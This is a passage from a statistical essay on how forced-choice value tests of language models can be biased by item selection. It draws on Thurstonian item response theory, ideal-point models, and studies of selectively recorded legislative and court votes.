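The fixed total also forces some of the scores to be negatively correlated. Suppose k scores all have the same variance v across models, and the average correlation between them is r. The variance of their total is then

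kv + k(k − 1)rv.

Since the total is the same for every model, its variance is zero, so r = −1/(k − 1). The correlation is −1 with two values and averages −1/3 with four. If models that score high on growth tend to score low on care, the two values may not be in tension, because the scoring alone would produce negative correlations.

Two models can rank values in the same way but differ in how strongly they favour all of them. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't capture this difference, because adding the same number to every strength leaves every probability unchanged. For example, one model might give up a lot of efficiency for honesty or kindness, and another hardly any. If both choose honesty over kindness equally often, a test that compares only those two values will give them identical profiles. The difference would appear only on items that compare honesty or kindness with something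 else, such as efficiency. For the same reason, a higher honesty score in one model than in another could mean that the first gives more weight to honesty or less weight to the other values tested.

### Thurstonian item response theory

Psychologists developed Thurstonian item response theory to turn forced choices into scores they can compare between respondents. It applies to questionnaires in which respondents say which of two statements describes them better. Each statement has a utility aθ, where θ is the respondent's position on the trait the statement measures and a is the statement's discrimination. The discrimination is negative for a reverse-keyed statement. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities.

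Suppose two statements measure different traits and both have a discrimination of 1. The answer depends on θ₁ − θ₂, so a respondent who is high on both traits gives the same answer as one who is low on both. If the second statement is reverse-keyed, with a discrimination of −1, the answer depends on θ₁ + θ₂, which distinguishes these two respondents. With both kinds of pair, the analyst can solve for each trait separately. Unequal discriminations also help, since 2θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂ together determine both traits. Comparing respondents therefore depends on the right mix of pairs and good estimates of the discriminations.

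In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) applied this method to socially desirable answering, the tendency to pick whatever makes a good impression. Swapping the options does not remove this tendency, so they tried pairing equally flattering statements.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people. Each persona had an assigned position on five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The models responded to 60 statements in two formats. In the first, they rated from 1 to 7 how accurately each statement described the persona. In the second, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and used a seven-point scale to show which one fitted better and by how much. They completed each format twice, once told to be honest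 and once told to give "a really good impression".

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement is on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings of 100 words for personality traits correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An algorithm then paired statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", which both scored 8.07. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18.

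Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons between the two sets of instructions. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress significantly shifted the estimated trait in the desirable direction in all 45 comparisons. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy. When the researchers correlated the estimated traits with the assigned ones, single ratings often recovered the personas better, though most models still had an average correlation of at least 0.5 with matched pairs. Some of the loss may be due to having less data, since 30 pairs give half as many answers as 60 ratings. Okada and colleagues suggest using single ratings where a model has no incentive to give socially desirable answers, and matched pairs for audits and surveys of values, where it may have one.

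The matching may also have made the test less able to detect the shift it was meant to prevent. In all 30 pairs, either both statements point toward the desirable end of their traits or both point toward the undesirable end. Suppose a model makes a persona look better by moving all five traits toward the desirable end by the same amount. The utilities of the two statements in a pair then rise or fall together, and if the discriminations are equal, the answer doesn't change. The small shifts could mean that the models stopped flattering the personas, or that the flattery had little effect on the answers to these pairs.

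The scores could correlate above 0.5 with the assigned traits even if the test completely missed each persona's general level, meaning its average desirability across the five traits. The researchers gave the traits roughly the correlations they have in people, so a persona with one desirable trait tends to have others. From those correlations, one can calculate that scores with perfect information about how each trait differs from the persona's average, but none about the average itself, would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned traits. The study also had no unmatched pairs, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the matching and how much from asking for comparisons.

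The models were playing assigned personalities, so these figures do not show how much socially desirable answering affects a profile of a model's own values. Matching value dilemmas in the same way would also introduce another selection. It would keep dilemmas in which both actions look equally respectable and drop those in which one is clearly more respectable, even if the dropped dilemmas are much more common in the target population. If a model also picks the more respectable action when real users ask for help, that habit is part of the behaviour the profile is meant to describe, so removing it would make the profile less accurate.

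## Ideal-point models and what they assume

Counting wins gives each language model a separate profile, which depends heavily on the dilemmas it was given. An ideal-point model is meant to correct for this. It uses the answers of many respondents at once to place respondents and items on one scale, so that choosing honesty when the truth would do great harm can count for more than choosing it when the truth would do no harm. Political scientists developed these models for legislators' recorded votes, which are also choices between two options.

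An ideal-point model can estimate positions without bias even when the set of items is slanted. Whether it does depends on how the researchers selected the items and on assumptions that language models can easily violate.

### From distances to probabilities

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive a widely used version from distances. Suppose a scale runs from kindness at the negative end to honesty at the positive end. A respondent with an ideal point at θ chooses between an option at ζ and an option at ψ. Its utility for each option falls with the squared distance to that option, apart from a random error:

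U(ζ) = −(θ − ζ)² + η

U(ψ) = −(θ − ψ)² + ν.

The respondent chooses the first option if U(ζ) is larger than U(ψ), which means that

ν − η < (θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)².

Both squares on the right contain θ², so it cancels and leaves

2(ζ − ψ)θ − (ζ² − ψ²).

If ν − η follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, dividing by σ gives

P(choose the first) = Φ(βθ − α), with β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and α = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ.

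In the item about the friend's first chapter, suppose that "the chapter is dull" lies at 0.8, "a lovely start" lies at −0.4, and σ is 1.2. Then β is 2 and α is 0.4. A respondent at 0.7 gives the honest answer with probability Φ(1) = 84%, and one at −0.3 gives it with probability Φ(−1) = 16%.

The coefficient β is the item's discrimination, or how strongly the answer depends on the respondent's position. It grows as the options move apart and shrinks as the noise increases. If both options lie at the same point, β is zero, and the answer provides no information about the respondent.

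A respondent is equally likely to choose either option when βθ = α. The position where this happens, θ = α/β, is the item's cut point. It is the midpoint between the two options, (ζ + ψ)/2, which is 0.2 in the example. If c is the cut point, the formula becomes Φ(β(θ − c)), so the probability depends only on the discrimination β and the respondent's position relative to the cut point.

The answers therefore don't determine where the options lie. Options at 0.5 and −0.1 with a σ of 0.6 would also give a β of 2 and an α of 0.4. An analyst can estimate how honest a respondent must be to prefer the honest option, but not how blunt that option is.

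This is also the two-parameter model of item response theory, which test designers use to measure ability. (The symbols vary. Wachter and colleagues used α for the discrimination and β for the cut point in their formula for refusals.) In an ability test, the cut point is the item's difficulty. A value scale has no right answers, so β can have either sign, and fitting the model shows which option lies toward which end. The analyst still has to decide what the ends mean.

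If the errors follow a slightly different distribution, the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), replaces Φ. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and the logistic one simplifies the algebra of selection.

### Agreement with a single statement

The answer depends on θ in one direction only because the two θ² terms cancel. If an item asks for agreement with one statement, there may be no second option to supply the other term. Suppose a respondent agrees when a statement at δ is close enough to its own position, so that −(θ − δ)² plus an error exceeds some threshold −τ. Then

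P(agree) = Φ((τ − (θ − δ)²)/σ).

This probability peaks at θ = δ and falls on both sides, so respondents at opposite ends of the scale can give the same answer. For example, a respondent that always tells the blunt truth will disagree with the statement "critics should soften bad news a little" because it is too soft, and one that never criticises will disagree because it is too harsh.

Models that allow for such a peak are called unfolding models. *The Polarization of American Politics* (1984) applies unfolding to the ratings that about thirty interest groups gave US senators each year. It treats a high rating as a short distance and a low rating as a long one, and looks for positions of groups and senators that reproduce these distances.

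A yes-or-no answer to a statement isn't necessarily a choice between two options with positions on the scale, because "no" may have no position of its own. Wachter and colleagues measured political leaning from degrees of agreement with single statements, using a model that assumes agreement with each statement either always rises or always falls as respondents move to the right. That works for a statement at either end of the political scale. For a moderate statement, the model could place a far-left and a far-right respondent at the same point, because both may disagree with it.

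### The Bayesian version and NOMINATE

The respondents' positions and the items' properties are both unknown, so a model with n respondents and m items on one scale has n + 2m quantities to estimate, or 1,168 for 100 senators and 534 votes. Clinton and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it with the answers. Their algorithm draws plausible utilities, item properties and ideal points in turn, each time conditioning on the latest values of the others. After many rounds, the draws give an estimate of each position and its uncertainty.

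The main alternative is NOMINATE, a family of programs that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed for the US Congress. It replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped curve:

P(choose the first) = logistic(b[exp(−w(θ − ζ)²/2) − exp(−w(θ − ψ)²/2)]),

where b and w are scaling constants. For a respondent very far from both options, both exponentials are close to zero, so it is nearly indifferent. Under squared distance, the same respondent would almost certainly pick the nearer option. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, report that the two methods nearly always give the same positions where both apply, and that any differences are typically at the extremes.

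The methods also use different items. By default, NOMINATE drops votes with fewer than 2.5% of members on the losing side, so which items it keeps depends on the responses. For the 106th House of Representatives, it used 871 votes, while Clinton and colleagues used all 1,073 that were not unanimous. On a test of twelve language models, the 2.5% rule would drop only unanimous items, because a single dissenter is 8% of the models.

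Clinton and Jackman prefer the Bayesian approach partly because votes are not a random sample. Classical statistics describes how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, and they see no obvious population from which a legislature's votes are one sample. With Bayesian estimation, they can work out what to believe given the votes that exist. The same argument applies to value dilemmas, but selection can still cause problems because Bayesian estimation needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the recorded answers. If a filter removed items because of their answers, the likelihood has to include the filter.

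Value tests also have far fewer respondents than most legislatures. With twelve language models and 1,000 items, there are 2,012 unknowns, and the two properties of each item are estimated from only twelve answers. Clinton and Jackman concede that priors can affect the results when there is so little data. An analyst can check for this by refitting the ideal-point model with different priors.

### How language models can break the assumptions

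An ideal-point model gives each respondent one stable position. Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, points out that if a legislator with position x votes under party pressure p, the votes reveal only the sum x + p, not the two separately. An operator's instructions could have the same effect on a language model. If they stay the same throughout the test, the fit will be just as good, but the estimated position will describe the language model together with its instructions.

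Instructions that vary cause a different problem. Suppose a language model's position is +1 under half of its prompts and −1 under the rest, and β is 2 in the logistic version. On items with a cut point of 0, it chooses honesty half the time, as does a model that is always at 0. On items with a cut point of 1, it chooses honesty 26% of the time, compared with 12% for the model that is always at 0. It will look like a moderate with erratic answers, although its position is not moderate under any prompt.

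A single scale also assumes that one position governs a respondent's choices in every conflict on the test. This assumption works quite well for modern US legislators. Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of the 1,073 House votes discriminated along one dimension, and that the one-dimensional model classified 89.9% of individual votes correctly. But a language model could easily put honesty above kindness and below loyalty, and other models might not tend to do the same. Analysts can add dimensions, which turns θ and β into lists of numbers, but each added dimension requires more data.

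The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the answers:

L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pᵢⱼ^yᵢⱼ (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^(1 − yᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is 1 if respondent i chooses the first option on item j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying is correct only if the answers are independent once the positions and item properties are fixed. Near-copies of a language model violate this. Two versions with much the same training may both misread an item, and the likelihood then counts one misreading as two pieces of evidence. Near-copies can also determine what the scale measures. With five models from one company and five from another, the dimension that explains most answers may simply separate the companies.

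Repeated replies from one model show how much its answers vary, but they provide little information about how models in general respond to an item. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a test needs at least five respondents per item. To meet it for their 105 items, they collected 105 replies from each of six models and counted these as 630 respondents. If the errors in two replies by the same model to the same item correlate at 0.5, the usual correction for clustered data reduces the effective number of respondents from 630 to 630/(1 + 104 × 0.5), or about 12.

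Near-copies of a scenario have a similar effect. Fifty rewordings of the dilemma about the dull chapter would count as fifty items. If a model answers them all the same way for a reason specific to that story, its standard error will be about seven times too small (√50 ≈ 7.1).

Ideal-point models also assume that each item has the same cut point and discrimination for every respondent. Suppose one language model interprets "say that the chapter is dull" as an insult, while others interpret it as useful feedback. The honest option then has a different position on the scale for that model, and its estimated honesty may differ from the others' just because it interpreted the option differently. Tests for differential item functioning can detect some of these cases.

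Finally, the scale needs a fixed origin, unit and direction. Doubling every position and cut point and halving every β leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does adding the same number to every position and cut point, or reversing the whole scale. In one dimension, Clinton and colleagues fix the scale either by placing two legislators at −1 and +1 or by giving the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second method does not fix the direction.

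Standardising in this way makes each model's position depend on which other models are tested. For example, adding a very kind model moves every other model toward honesty. Twelve nearly identical models will also spread out as widely as twelve very different ones, and only the lower discriminations will show that the real differences are small. Placing two reference models at fixed points avoids these problems, but the reference models must stay the same from one test to the next. Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned their liberal and conservative versions partly to calibrate the scale.

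### Selecting items by their properties

If the ideal-point model is correct, researchers can choose items by topic, cut point or discrimination without biasing the positions. Let y be the respondents' answers to an item. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | kept, θ, item) = P(y | θ, item) × P(kept | y, θ, item) / P(kept | θ, item).

If the chance of keeping an item depends only on the item's properties, knowing the answers does not change that chance. The probabilities of keeping the item with and without knowing the answers therefore cancel, so the ordinary likelihood is correct for the kept items and the selection is ignorable.

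In the logistic version with a β of 2 for every item, a language model at 0 chooses honesty on 88% of easy items (cut point −1) and 12% of hard items (cut point +1). Its overall share of honest choices is 80% if 90% of the items are easy, 50% if half are easy, and 20% if 90% are hard. An analyst who knows the cut points will estimate a position near 0 from any of the three tests.

Estimating the cut points requires answers from other respondents, so an analyst who tests only one language model cannot separate its position from the difficulty of the items. A model's position also differs from the share of situations in which it chooses honesty. To predict that share in the target population, the analyst needs the cut points of situations in that population. A test that never sampled those situations doesn't provide their cut points, however accurately it estimates the model's position.

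Selecting items by their properties does change precision. In the logistic version, an item's information about θ is β²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the honest choice. With a β of 2, this is 1 when the cut point is at the respondent's own position and 0.07 when it is two units away. If the item properties are known, a hundred items at the respondent's position give a standard error of 0.10, and a hundred items two units away give 0.38.

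When information is scarce, imprecision is hard to distinguish from bias. Clinton simulated 51 legislators and 1,000 policies under several rules that determined which proposals came to a vote. Some rules left stretches of the scale with no cut points. The average estimates still correlated with the true positions at 0.96 or more in every setting. But when the random error in voting was small, the estimated positions of legislators on an empty stretch clustered because those legislators cast the same votes. With a moderate error, the estimated distance between two key legislators was 0.64 when cut points were spread evenly and 0.37 under one of the selective rules, even though the correlations with the true positions were above 0.98.

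A larger error removed most of the clustering. Legislators who sometimes vote against their position do so more often the closer they are to a cut point, so the frequency of these votes shows their distance from it. Language models that answer very consistently are closer to the low-error case, so a high correlation with the true positions is not enough to interpret the gaps between models.

Researchers can even choose items based on answers, provided that the answers come from other respondents. For example, they might keep the dilemmas that divide ten older models and then test new models on them. Given the item properties, the older models' answers provide no further information about the new models' answers, so the selection is ignorable. This argument fails if a new model is a near-copy of an older one. Retesting the older models on the kept items isn't safe either, because a model may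 repeat the quirk that helped get an item selected.

### Filters that depend on the answers

If a filter uses the answers of the tested models themselves, the ordinary likelihood is wrong. It gives the probability of a pattern of answers among all patterns, but some of these patterns could never have reached the data. Let A be the set of patterns that pass the filter. The correct likelihood for a kept item is

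P(y | kept) = P(y) / Σ P(y′), summing over all patterns y′ in A.

The denominator is the probability that the item passes, and it depends on the positions the analyst wants to estimate. Twelve models choosing between two options can produce 4,096 patterns, few enough for a computer to sum over for every item.

With two models the formula becomes very simple. In the logistic version, model 1's odds of choosing honesty on an item are exp(β(θ₁ − c)), and model 2's are exp(β(θ₂ − c)). If P₁ and P₂ are the corresponding probabilities, the odds that model 1 is the honest one when they disagree are

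P₁(1 − P₂) / ((1 − P₁)P₂) = exp(β(θ₁ − c)) / exp(β(θ₂ − c)) = exp(β(θ₁ − θ₂)).

Model 1's share of honest choices among the disagreements is therefore

logistic(β(θ₁ − θ₂)).

The share depends only on the distance between the models, not on the cut point. This is why keeping only the items on which the models disagree hides their overall level of honesty.

For the earlier pair of models with honesty rates of 90% and 80%, the odds are 9 and 4, and the formula again gives 69%. An analyst who ignores the filter will compare log-odds of 0.81 for one model and −0.81 for the other, a gap of 1.62. The corrected likelihood gives the true gap, ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81, so ignoring the filter doubles the gap in this case.

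Knowing how many items the filter removed narrows down the overall level but does not determine it. Suppose all the items have the same cut point and the two models disagreed on 26% of them. Rates of 90% and 80% fit both this figure and the 0.81 gap, but so do rates of 20% and 10%. To tell which pair is correct, the analyst would need to know which way the models agreed on at least some of the discarded items.

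The correction also assumes independence. If one model gives the honest answer in every disagreement, as in the earlier example of overlapping lapses, the formula puts the two models infinitely far apart, however close their overall rates are. Near-copies are the most likely to produce this pattern. If the answers to the discarded items exist, adding a random sample of them is safer than relying on this correction.

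### How the choice of topics turns the scale

Selection by topic can be ignored only if a single position governs a model's answers on every topic. Suppose a test contains 90 dilemmas about feedback to friends and ten about employers' secrets, and the models' honesty with friends is unrelated to their honesty about employers' secrets. A one-dimensional fit will mainly reflect honesty with friends, because that explains the most answers. If it predicts 95% of the answers to the feedback dilemmas and 60% of the answers to the others, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%.

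A test made up mostly of dilemmas about friends and a test with 90 dilemmas about employers and ten about friends could reach the same accuracy, but their scales would measure different things. A language model that is frank with friends and discreet about employers would be near the honest end of the first scale and near the opposite end of the second. This difference would come from the choice of dilemmas, without anyone filtering the answers, and the overall fit would not reveal it.

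In practice the two kinds of honesty are probably somewhat related. The scale then measures a mix of both, weighted toward whichever topic has more items. Low discrimination on the smaller topic's items is a sign of this. Fitting the topics separately and comparing the positions is a more direct check, if each topic has enough items.

### Moderates who look extreme

A narrow range of cut points can make moderate respondents look extreme. The table shows four language models with positions on a scale from kindness (−1) to honesty (+1), all answering without error. H is the honest option and K is the kind one, and each column of answers is for one item.

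| Model | True position | Cut point −0.6 | Cut point −0.1 | Cut point 0 | Cut point 0.1 | Cut point 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.9 | K | K | K | K | K |
| Q | −0.3 | H | K | K | K | K |
| R | 0.3 | H | H | H | H | K |
| S | 0.9 | H | H | H | H | H |

A test with cut points at −0.6, 0 and 0.6 gives P, Q, R and S honesty scores of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which match their spacing on the scale. A test with cut points at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 gives them scores of 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, so Q looks as committed to kindness as P, and R looks as committed to honesty as S. Adding more items with cut points between −0.1 and 0.1 would not change these scores.

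James Snyder's *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) describes this effect in the scores that interest groups give members of Congress. As Kisaalita recounts in *Pick Your Poison* (2020), the groups tend to choose close votes, so scores cluster at the two ends and many moderates look more extreme than they do on the full record. A close vote has a cut point near the middle of the legislature. A filter that keeps dilemmas on which language models split evenly will likewise favour cut points in the middle of those models.

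An ideal-point model does not necessarily correct the error caused by a narrow selection of items. P and Q give identical answers on the narrow test, so the model must give them the same position. The model also fits perfectly, since one cut point between Q and R explains every answer.

Some random error helps to separate P and Q, at least in principle. With a cut point of 0 and a β of 10 in the logistic version, Q chooses honesty on 4.7% of items and P on about 0.01%. But on a test of 20 such items, Q has a 38% chance of choosing kindness every time. A much longer test would separate the two, but the estimated distance between them would depend on the shape the analyst assumes for the curve far from the cut point. The squared-distance model and NOMINATE assume different shapes there.

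*Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) proposes adjusting the ratings and finds in simulations that the adjusted ratings follow legislators' preferences more closely. For a new value test, it is better to include items with cut points across the whole scale, because they supply the missing information directly. This means keeping some dilemmas that nearly every model answers the same way.

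If a respondent's views differ by topic, a score does not measure how extreme those views are, even when the items have a wide range of cut points. Broockman (2015) argues that ideology scores measure how consistently a person takes one side across issues. A language model that is brutally frank with strangers and lies freely to friends might choose honesty on half of the items. A model that gives tactful but truthful answers to both groups, and is close to the cut point on every item, might do the same. Both would score in the middle of the scale, although only the second is moderate.

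## What selected votes did to estimates of legislators and judges

Political scientists faced this selection problem long before anyone tested a language model. They estimate legislators' ideal points from roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. But most parliaments settle many questions by voice or a show of hands, without recording individual choices, and politicians usually decide which votes go on the record. The recorded votes are therefore a selected set of items, and the legislators being measured do much of the selecting.

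Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, catalogued the voting rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 105 of the chambers, the normal way of voting leaves no individual record, and only 18 use roll calls for everything. For 15 chambers with fairly low hurdles to requesting a roll call, they also obtained counts of all votes. On average, only 12% were roll calls. In the Dutch lower house, where a single member can demand one, there were 96 among 18,594 votes. (The average is probably closer to 10%. The article gives Switzerland's share as 66%, but the original Swiss data, described below, put it at 35%.)

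### Comparing recorded and unrecorded votes

Around 2000, the European Parliament normally held a roll call only if a political group or 32 members requested it (Gabel and Carrubba, 2004, *The European Parliament and Transnational Political Conflict*). Researchers had concluded from these roll calls that the groups were very united and competed mainly along a left–right line. Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2004) objected in *A Second Look at Legislative Behavior in the European Parliament* that in most years more than three quarters of votes were not roll calls, and that the groups had reasons to request roll calls where they expected a particular level of unity.

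The same team's second article, *Off the Record* (2006), examined a whole year of votes, of which only 173 out of 2,405 were roll calls. In *If all votes were recorded*, Broniecki and Høyland summarise how roll calls differed from other votes. Requests for them were more common in some policy areas and from some groups, and they tended to miss the votes that mattered most for policy. Broniecki and Høyland also cite a replication for 2013 that found only minuscule differences, so the problem may vary from year to year. Neither comparison could show whether the members' estimated positions were wrong, because nobody knows how individual members voted when there was no roll call.

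Swiss data come much closer to answering that question. From 1994, an electronic system in the lower house recorded every member's vote, but for years the house published only some of the results. It automatically published certain kinds of vote, such as final votes on bills, and published any other vote if 30 members requested it. The parliamentary service gave the unpublished records to a researcher in confidence. *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes* (Hug, 2006) could therefore analyse all 6,052 votes from 1995 to 2003.

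Hug measured each party's cohesion on a vote with the Rice index,

|yes − no| / (yes + no),

where yes and no are the numbers of party members on each side. The index is 1 if the whole party votes the same way and 0 if it splits evenly. A split of 85 to 15 gives 0.7. The table shows the averages for six parties from 1995 to 1999.

| Party | Unpublished (1,855 votes) | Published automatically (546) | Published on request (389) |
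|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Radicals | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Liberals | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| People's Party | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Greens | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Social Democrats | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The Christian Democrats almost always voted together in the automatically published votes, but were one of the most divided parties in the requested ones. Hug suggests that members had already resolved most conflicts by the time of a final vote, though parties may also have pressed their members harder at that stage. Members seem to have requested publication when the centre parties were split, but the Social Democrats were at their most united on these votes. Pooling the two published groups doesn't fix the problem, because it gives the Christian Democrats a cohesion of 0.87, compared with 0.76 on the unpublished votes.

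Hug also tried to correct the figures from the requested votes with a selection model, which is related to the joint models for refusals. The model used the type of motion to predict which votes members would ask to have published. About half of the corrected figures were closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. Hug finds this encouraging, but corrections in random directions would do about as well. The corrections were also tiny. For the Radicals in 1995–1999, the model changed the estimate from 0.699 to 0.697, while the true figure, excluding the automatically published votes, was 0.764. The type of motion is evidently too weakly related to members' reasons for requesting publication.

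Selection had less effect on the estimated policy positions. Hug reports that the policy space estimated from the published votes did not differ significantly from the one estimated from all votes. He thinks this is because the Swiss rules required at least one published vote on every bill. If so, this requirement protected the estimates of policy positions, even though the same votes were misleading about party unity.

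### Laws that passed without a roll call

In *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski (2008) checked more than 35,000 laws and found that only 11.9% had received a roll call of any kind in the House of Representatives, 7.9% in the Senate and 5.5% in both.

The share of laws passed without a roll call varied with topic and importance. About 98% of laws that benefit a small group of constituents, such as those for local projects, passed without a roll call in either chamber, compared with 77% of laws on domestic affairs. Clinton and Lapinski suggest that members can easily claim credit for a local project without a recorded vote and may prefer not to advertise their support for other members' projects. About 46% of the 3,500 most notable laws had no House roll call, compared with about 24% of the top 500.

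A missing roll call does not prove that everyone agreed. The House held no roll call on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which deeply concerned southern members, but held one on the Home Owners' Loan Act of 1933, which passed 383 to 3.

Clinton and Lapinski could not re-estimate the members' positions because they had no individual votes for the other laws, but they explain what would happen if all the unrecorded votes had been unanimous. Suppose one Congress passes a single bill on a party-line vote, and another passes the same bill in the same way plus a thousand others unanimously by voice. The roll calls are identical, so the estimated positions are too. But the parties disagree on every bill in the first Congress and on 0.1% of the bills in the second. Leaving out unanimous items therefore does not change the estimated positions, but it greatly exaggerates how often the respondents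 disagree.

### How leaders' requests can change the votes

Requesting a roll call can change how legislators vote, as well as which votes are recorded. In *Legislative Voting Behavior, Seen and Unseen* (2008), Carrubba, Gabel and Hug build a game-theoretic model in which party leaders request roll calls to enforce discipline. In their model, leaders can reward loyal members and punish disloyal ones only if they can see how each member voted, so they have a reason to request a roll call when a bill matters to them, the result is in doubt and they expect the pressure to work.

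Suppose that 80 of a party's 100 members would follow the leadership in a show of hands, but 95 would do so in a roll call. Loyalty measured from roll calls will then be 95%, even if the leaders choose the votes at random. No weighting of the roll calls can recover the 80%, because the data don't include how members would have voted unobserved. Leaders can also request roll calls to embarrass a divided rival, and the record will then make that rival look less united than it usually is.

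Researchers have used changes in the European Parliament's rules to test how much this matters, but their results conflict. From 2009, the Parliament required roll calls for all final votes on legislation. In *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, Hix, Noury and Roland compared these final votes with votes on amendments and non-legislative matters, before and after the change. They found no large differences in the cohesion of the main groups and concluded that the selection biases were negligible.

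Broniecki and Høyland used a later change, the move to remote voting during the pandemic. From May 2020 to March 2022, roll calls made up 97.6% of all votes, compared with 44.5% in the rest of the period they studied. Final votes were roll calls throughout, so they used these to account for the other effects of the pandemic. They found that when members have to request roll calls, the recorded votes look closer and members look more loyal than they would if every vote were a roll call. Their explanation is that leaders don't spend effort instructing members on votes too minor to be worth a request.

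The two findings may both be right, because they concern different votes. The 2009 rule applied to final votes, which come after most compromises have been made, whereas the pandemic rule mainly added amendment votes to the record, and more of the conflict takes place over amendments. The pandemic comparison is less secure in one respect, because if voting from home affected loyalty on amendments more than on final votes, that difference would look like an effect of the recording rule.

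### Whether a varied record is good enough

Many researchers accept that roll calls are not a random sample but argue that a large and varied record is good enough. Poole and Rosenthal, who developed NOMINATE, call the selection argument "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" for the US Congress, because its roll calls cover a wide mix of issues. Others argue that the record will be large and diverse wherever roll calls are easy to request.

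Ainsley and colleagues answer the second argument with their counts. In the five chambers where a single member can request a roll call, less than 1% of votes were roll calls on average. They answer the first by simulating legislatures in which they knew every vote. Each had 100 members in two parties. Members always voted for the option closer to their own position, whether or not the vote was a roll call, so the simulation left out the effect of discipline. Any member could request a roll call. Doing so carried a small penalty, and the benefit was showing that the member's party was more united than the other.

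A simplified example shows how this motive affects which votes are recorded. Suppose the left party's members are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the right party's from 0 to 2, and someone requests a roll call whenever one party is at least 10 percentage points more united than the other. On a vote with a cut point of 0.2, 90% of the right party is to the right of the cut point and 60% of the left party is to the left. The right party is 30 points more united, so the vote is recorded. With a cut point of 0.5, both parties are 75% united, so nobody requests a roll call.

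In general, the gap in unity for a cut point c between 0 and 1 is

|0.5 − c|,

so votes with cut points between 0.4 and 0.6 stay off the record. Members whose positions lie in that interval differ only on those votes. On every roll call they vote alike, so they all get the same estimated position.

The full simulations produced the same pattern. At most three members away from the extremes shared a position when Ainsley and colleagues estimated positions from all votes, but a large share of the moderates did when they used only the roll calls, and in many legislatures a majority did. Which cut points are missing determines whether this error occurs or its reverse, artificial extremism, in which a record made up of close votes pushes moderates toward the ends of the scale.

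The simulations also show why a mix of topics offers little protection. In one set, the legislators' views varied along two separate dimensions, and 11% of the votes were recorded as roll calls. Although the record contained plenty of votes on both dimensions, common methods missed the second dimension in five to ten of 25 legislatures, depending on the criterion, compared with at most one when they used all the votes. Most of the votes that would have revealed it went unrecorded because nobody had a reason to record them.

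Adding more roll calls did not help either if they remained about a tenth of all votes. But once roll calls made up a quarter of all votes, the methods found the second dimension almost as often as they did with the complete record. That fits the Swiss result, where about 35% of votes were public and the policy space barely changed. Moderates were harder to separate. Even with 64% of votes recorded, about 10% of members had the same estimated position in the middle, compared with 3% when every vote was available.

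These figures depend on the assumed motive and on the assumption that members never vote against their position. Ainsley and colleagues found that small or moderate random error changed little. With a lot of error, the moderates no longer had identical estimates, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell them apart. The simulations show that a record can be large, cover many topics and still lack the votes needed to place the members in the middle of a chamber, though they don't prove that the estimates for any real parliament are wrong.

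### Cases that a court chooses

Researchers estimate the ideal points of US Supreme Court justices from their votes in cases the Court has chosen to hear. The Court receives thousands of petitions a year and decides fewer than a hundred cases. It generally hears a case if four of the nine justices vote to do so, often because lower courts have disagreed about the law. Difficult questions are therefore far more common among the cases it decides than among the petitions.

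If the justices would agree on nearly all the rejected petitions, the effect is the same as with Clinton and Lapinski's thousand unanimous bills. The estimated positions stay the same, but the justices seem to disagree more often than they would over all petitions. If they choose cases for the legal question alone, the selection is ignorable.

The estimated positions can be biased if the justices choose cases by how they expect a particular colleague to vote. Suppose four justices want to move the law in one direction and need a fifth vote. Among 20 similar petitions, the justice in the middle would vote with them on 10 and against them on 10. If the four can predict most of these votes, they might accept all 10 favourable cases and only two of the others. The middle justice then votes with them in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%, and appears much closer to them than if the court had heard all 20.

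This bias arises only if the four know something about the particular case. If they know only the middle justice's general position, they can't distinguish among petitions with the same cut point, and the selection remains ignorable. An opposing group of four could also bring in the cases the first group avoids, which would offset some of the bias.

Hug could use real votes that the Swiss members had cast on the unpublished questions. No such comparison is possible for these cases, because the justices never answered the questions in most of the rejected petitions. The private papers of some former justices show who voted to hear a petition, but not how each of them would have decided it.

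### Returning to the discarded items

In AI tests, the tester chooses which of a language model's answers go on the record. The model can affect this choice only by refusing some items, so there is no direct equivalent of a party leader's request.

The tester also has a remedy that is rarely available to legislative scholars, which is to put the discarded items to the model later. In the first section's example, the test kept 180 of 1,000 situations, and the model chose honesty in 44% of them. Suppose the tester now asks about a random 100 of the 820 discarded situations and the model chooses honesty in 88. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

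0.18 × 44% + 0.82 × 88% = 80%,

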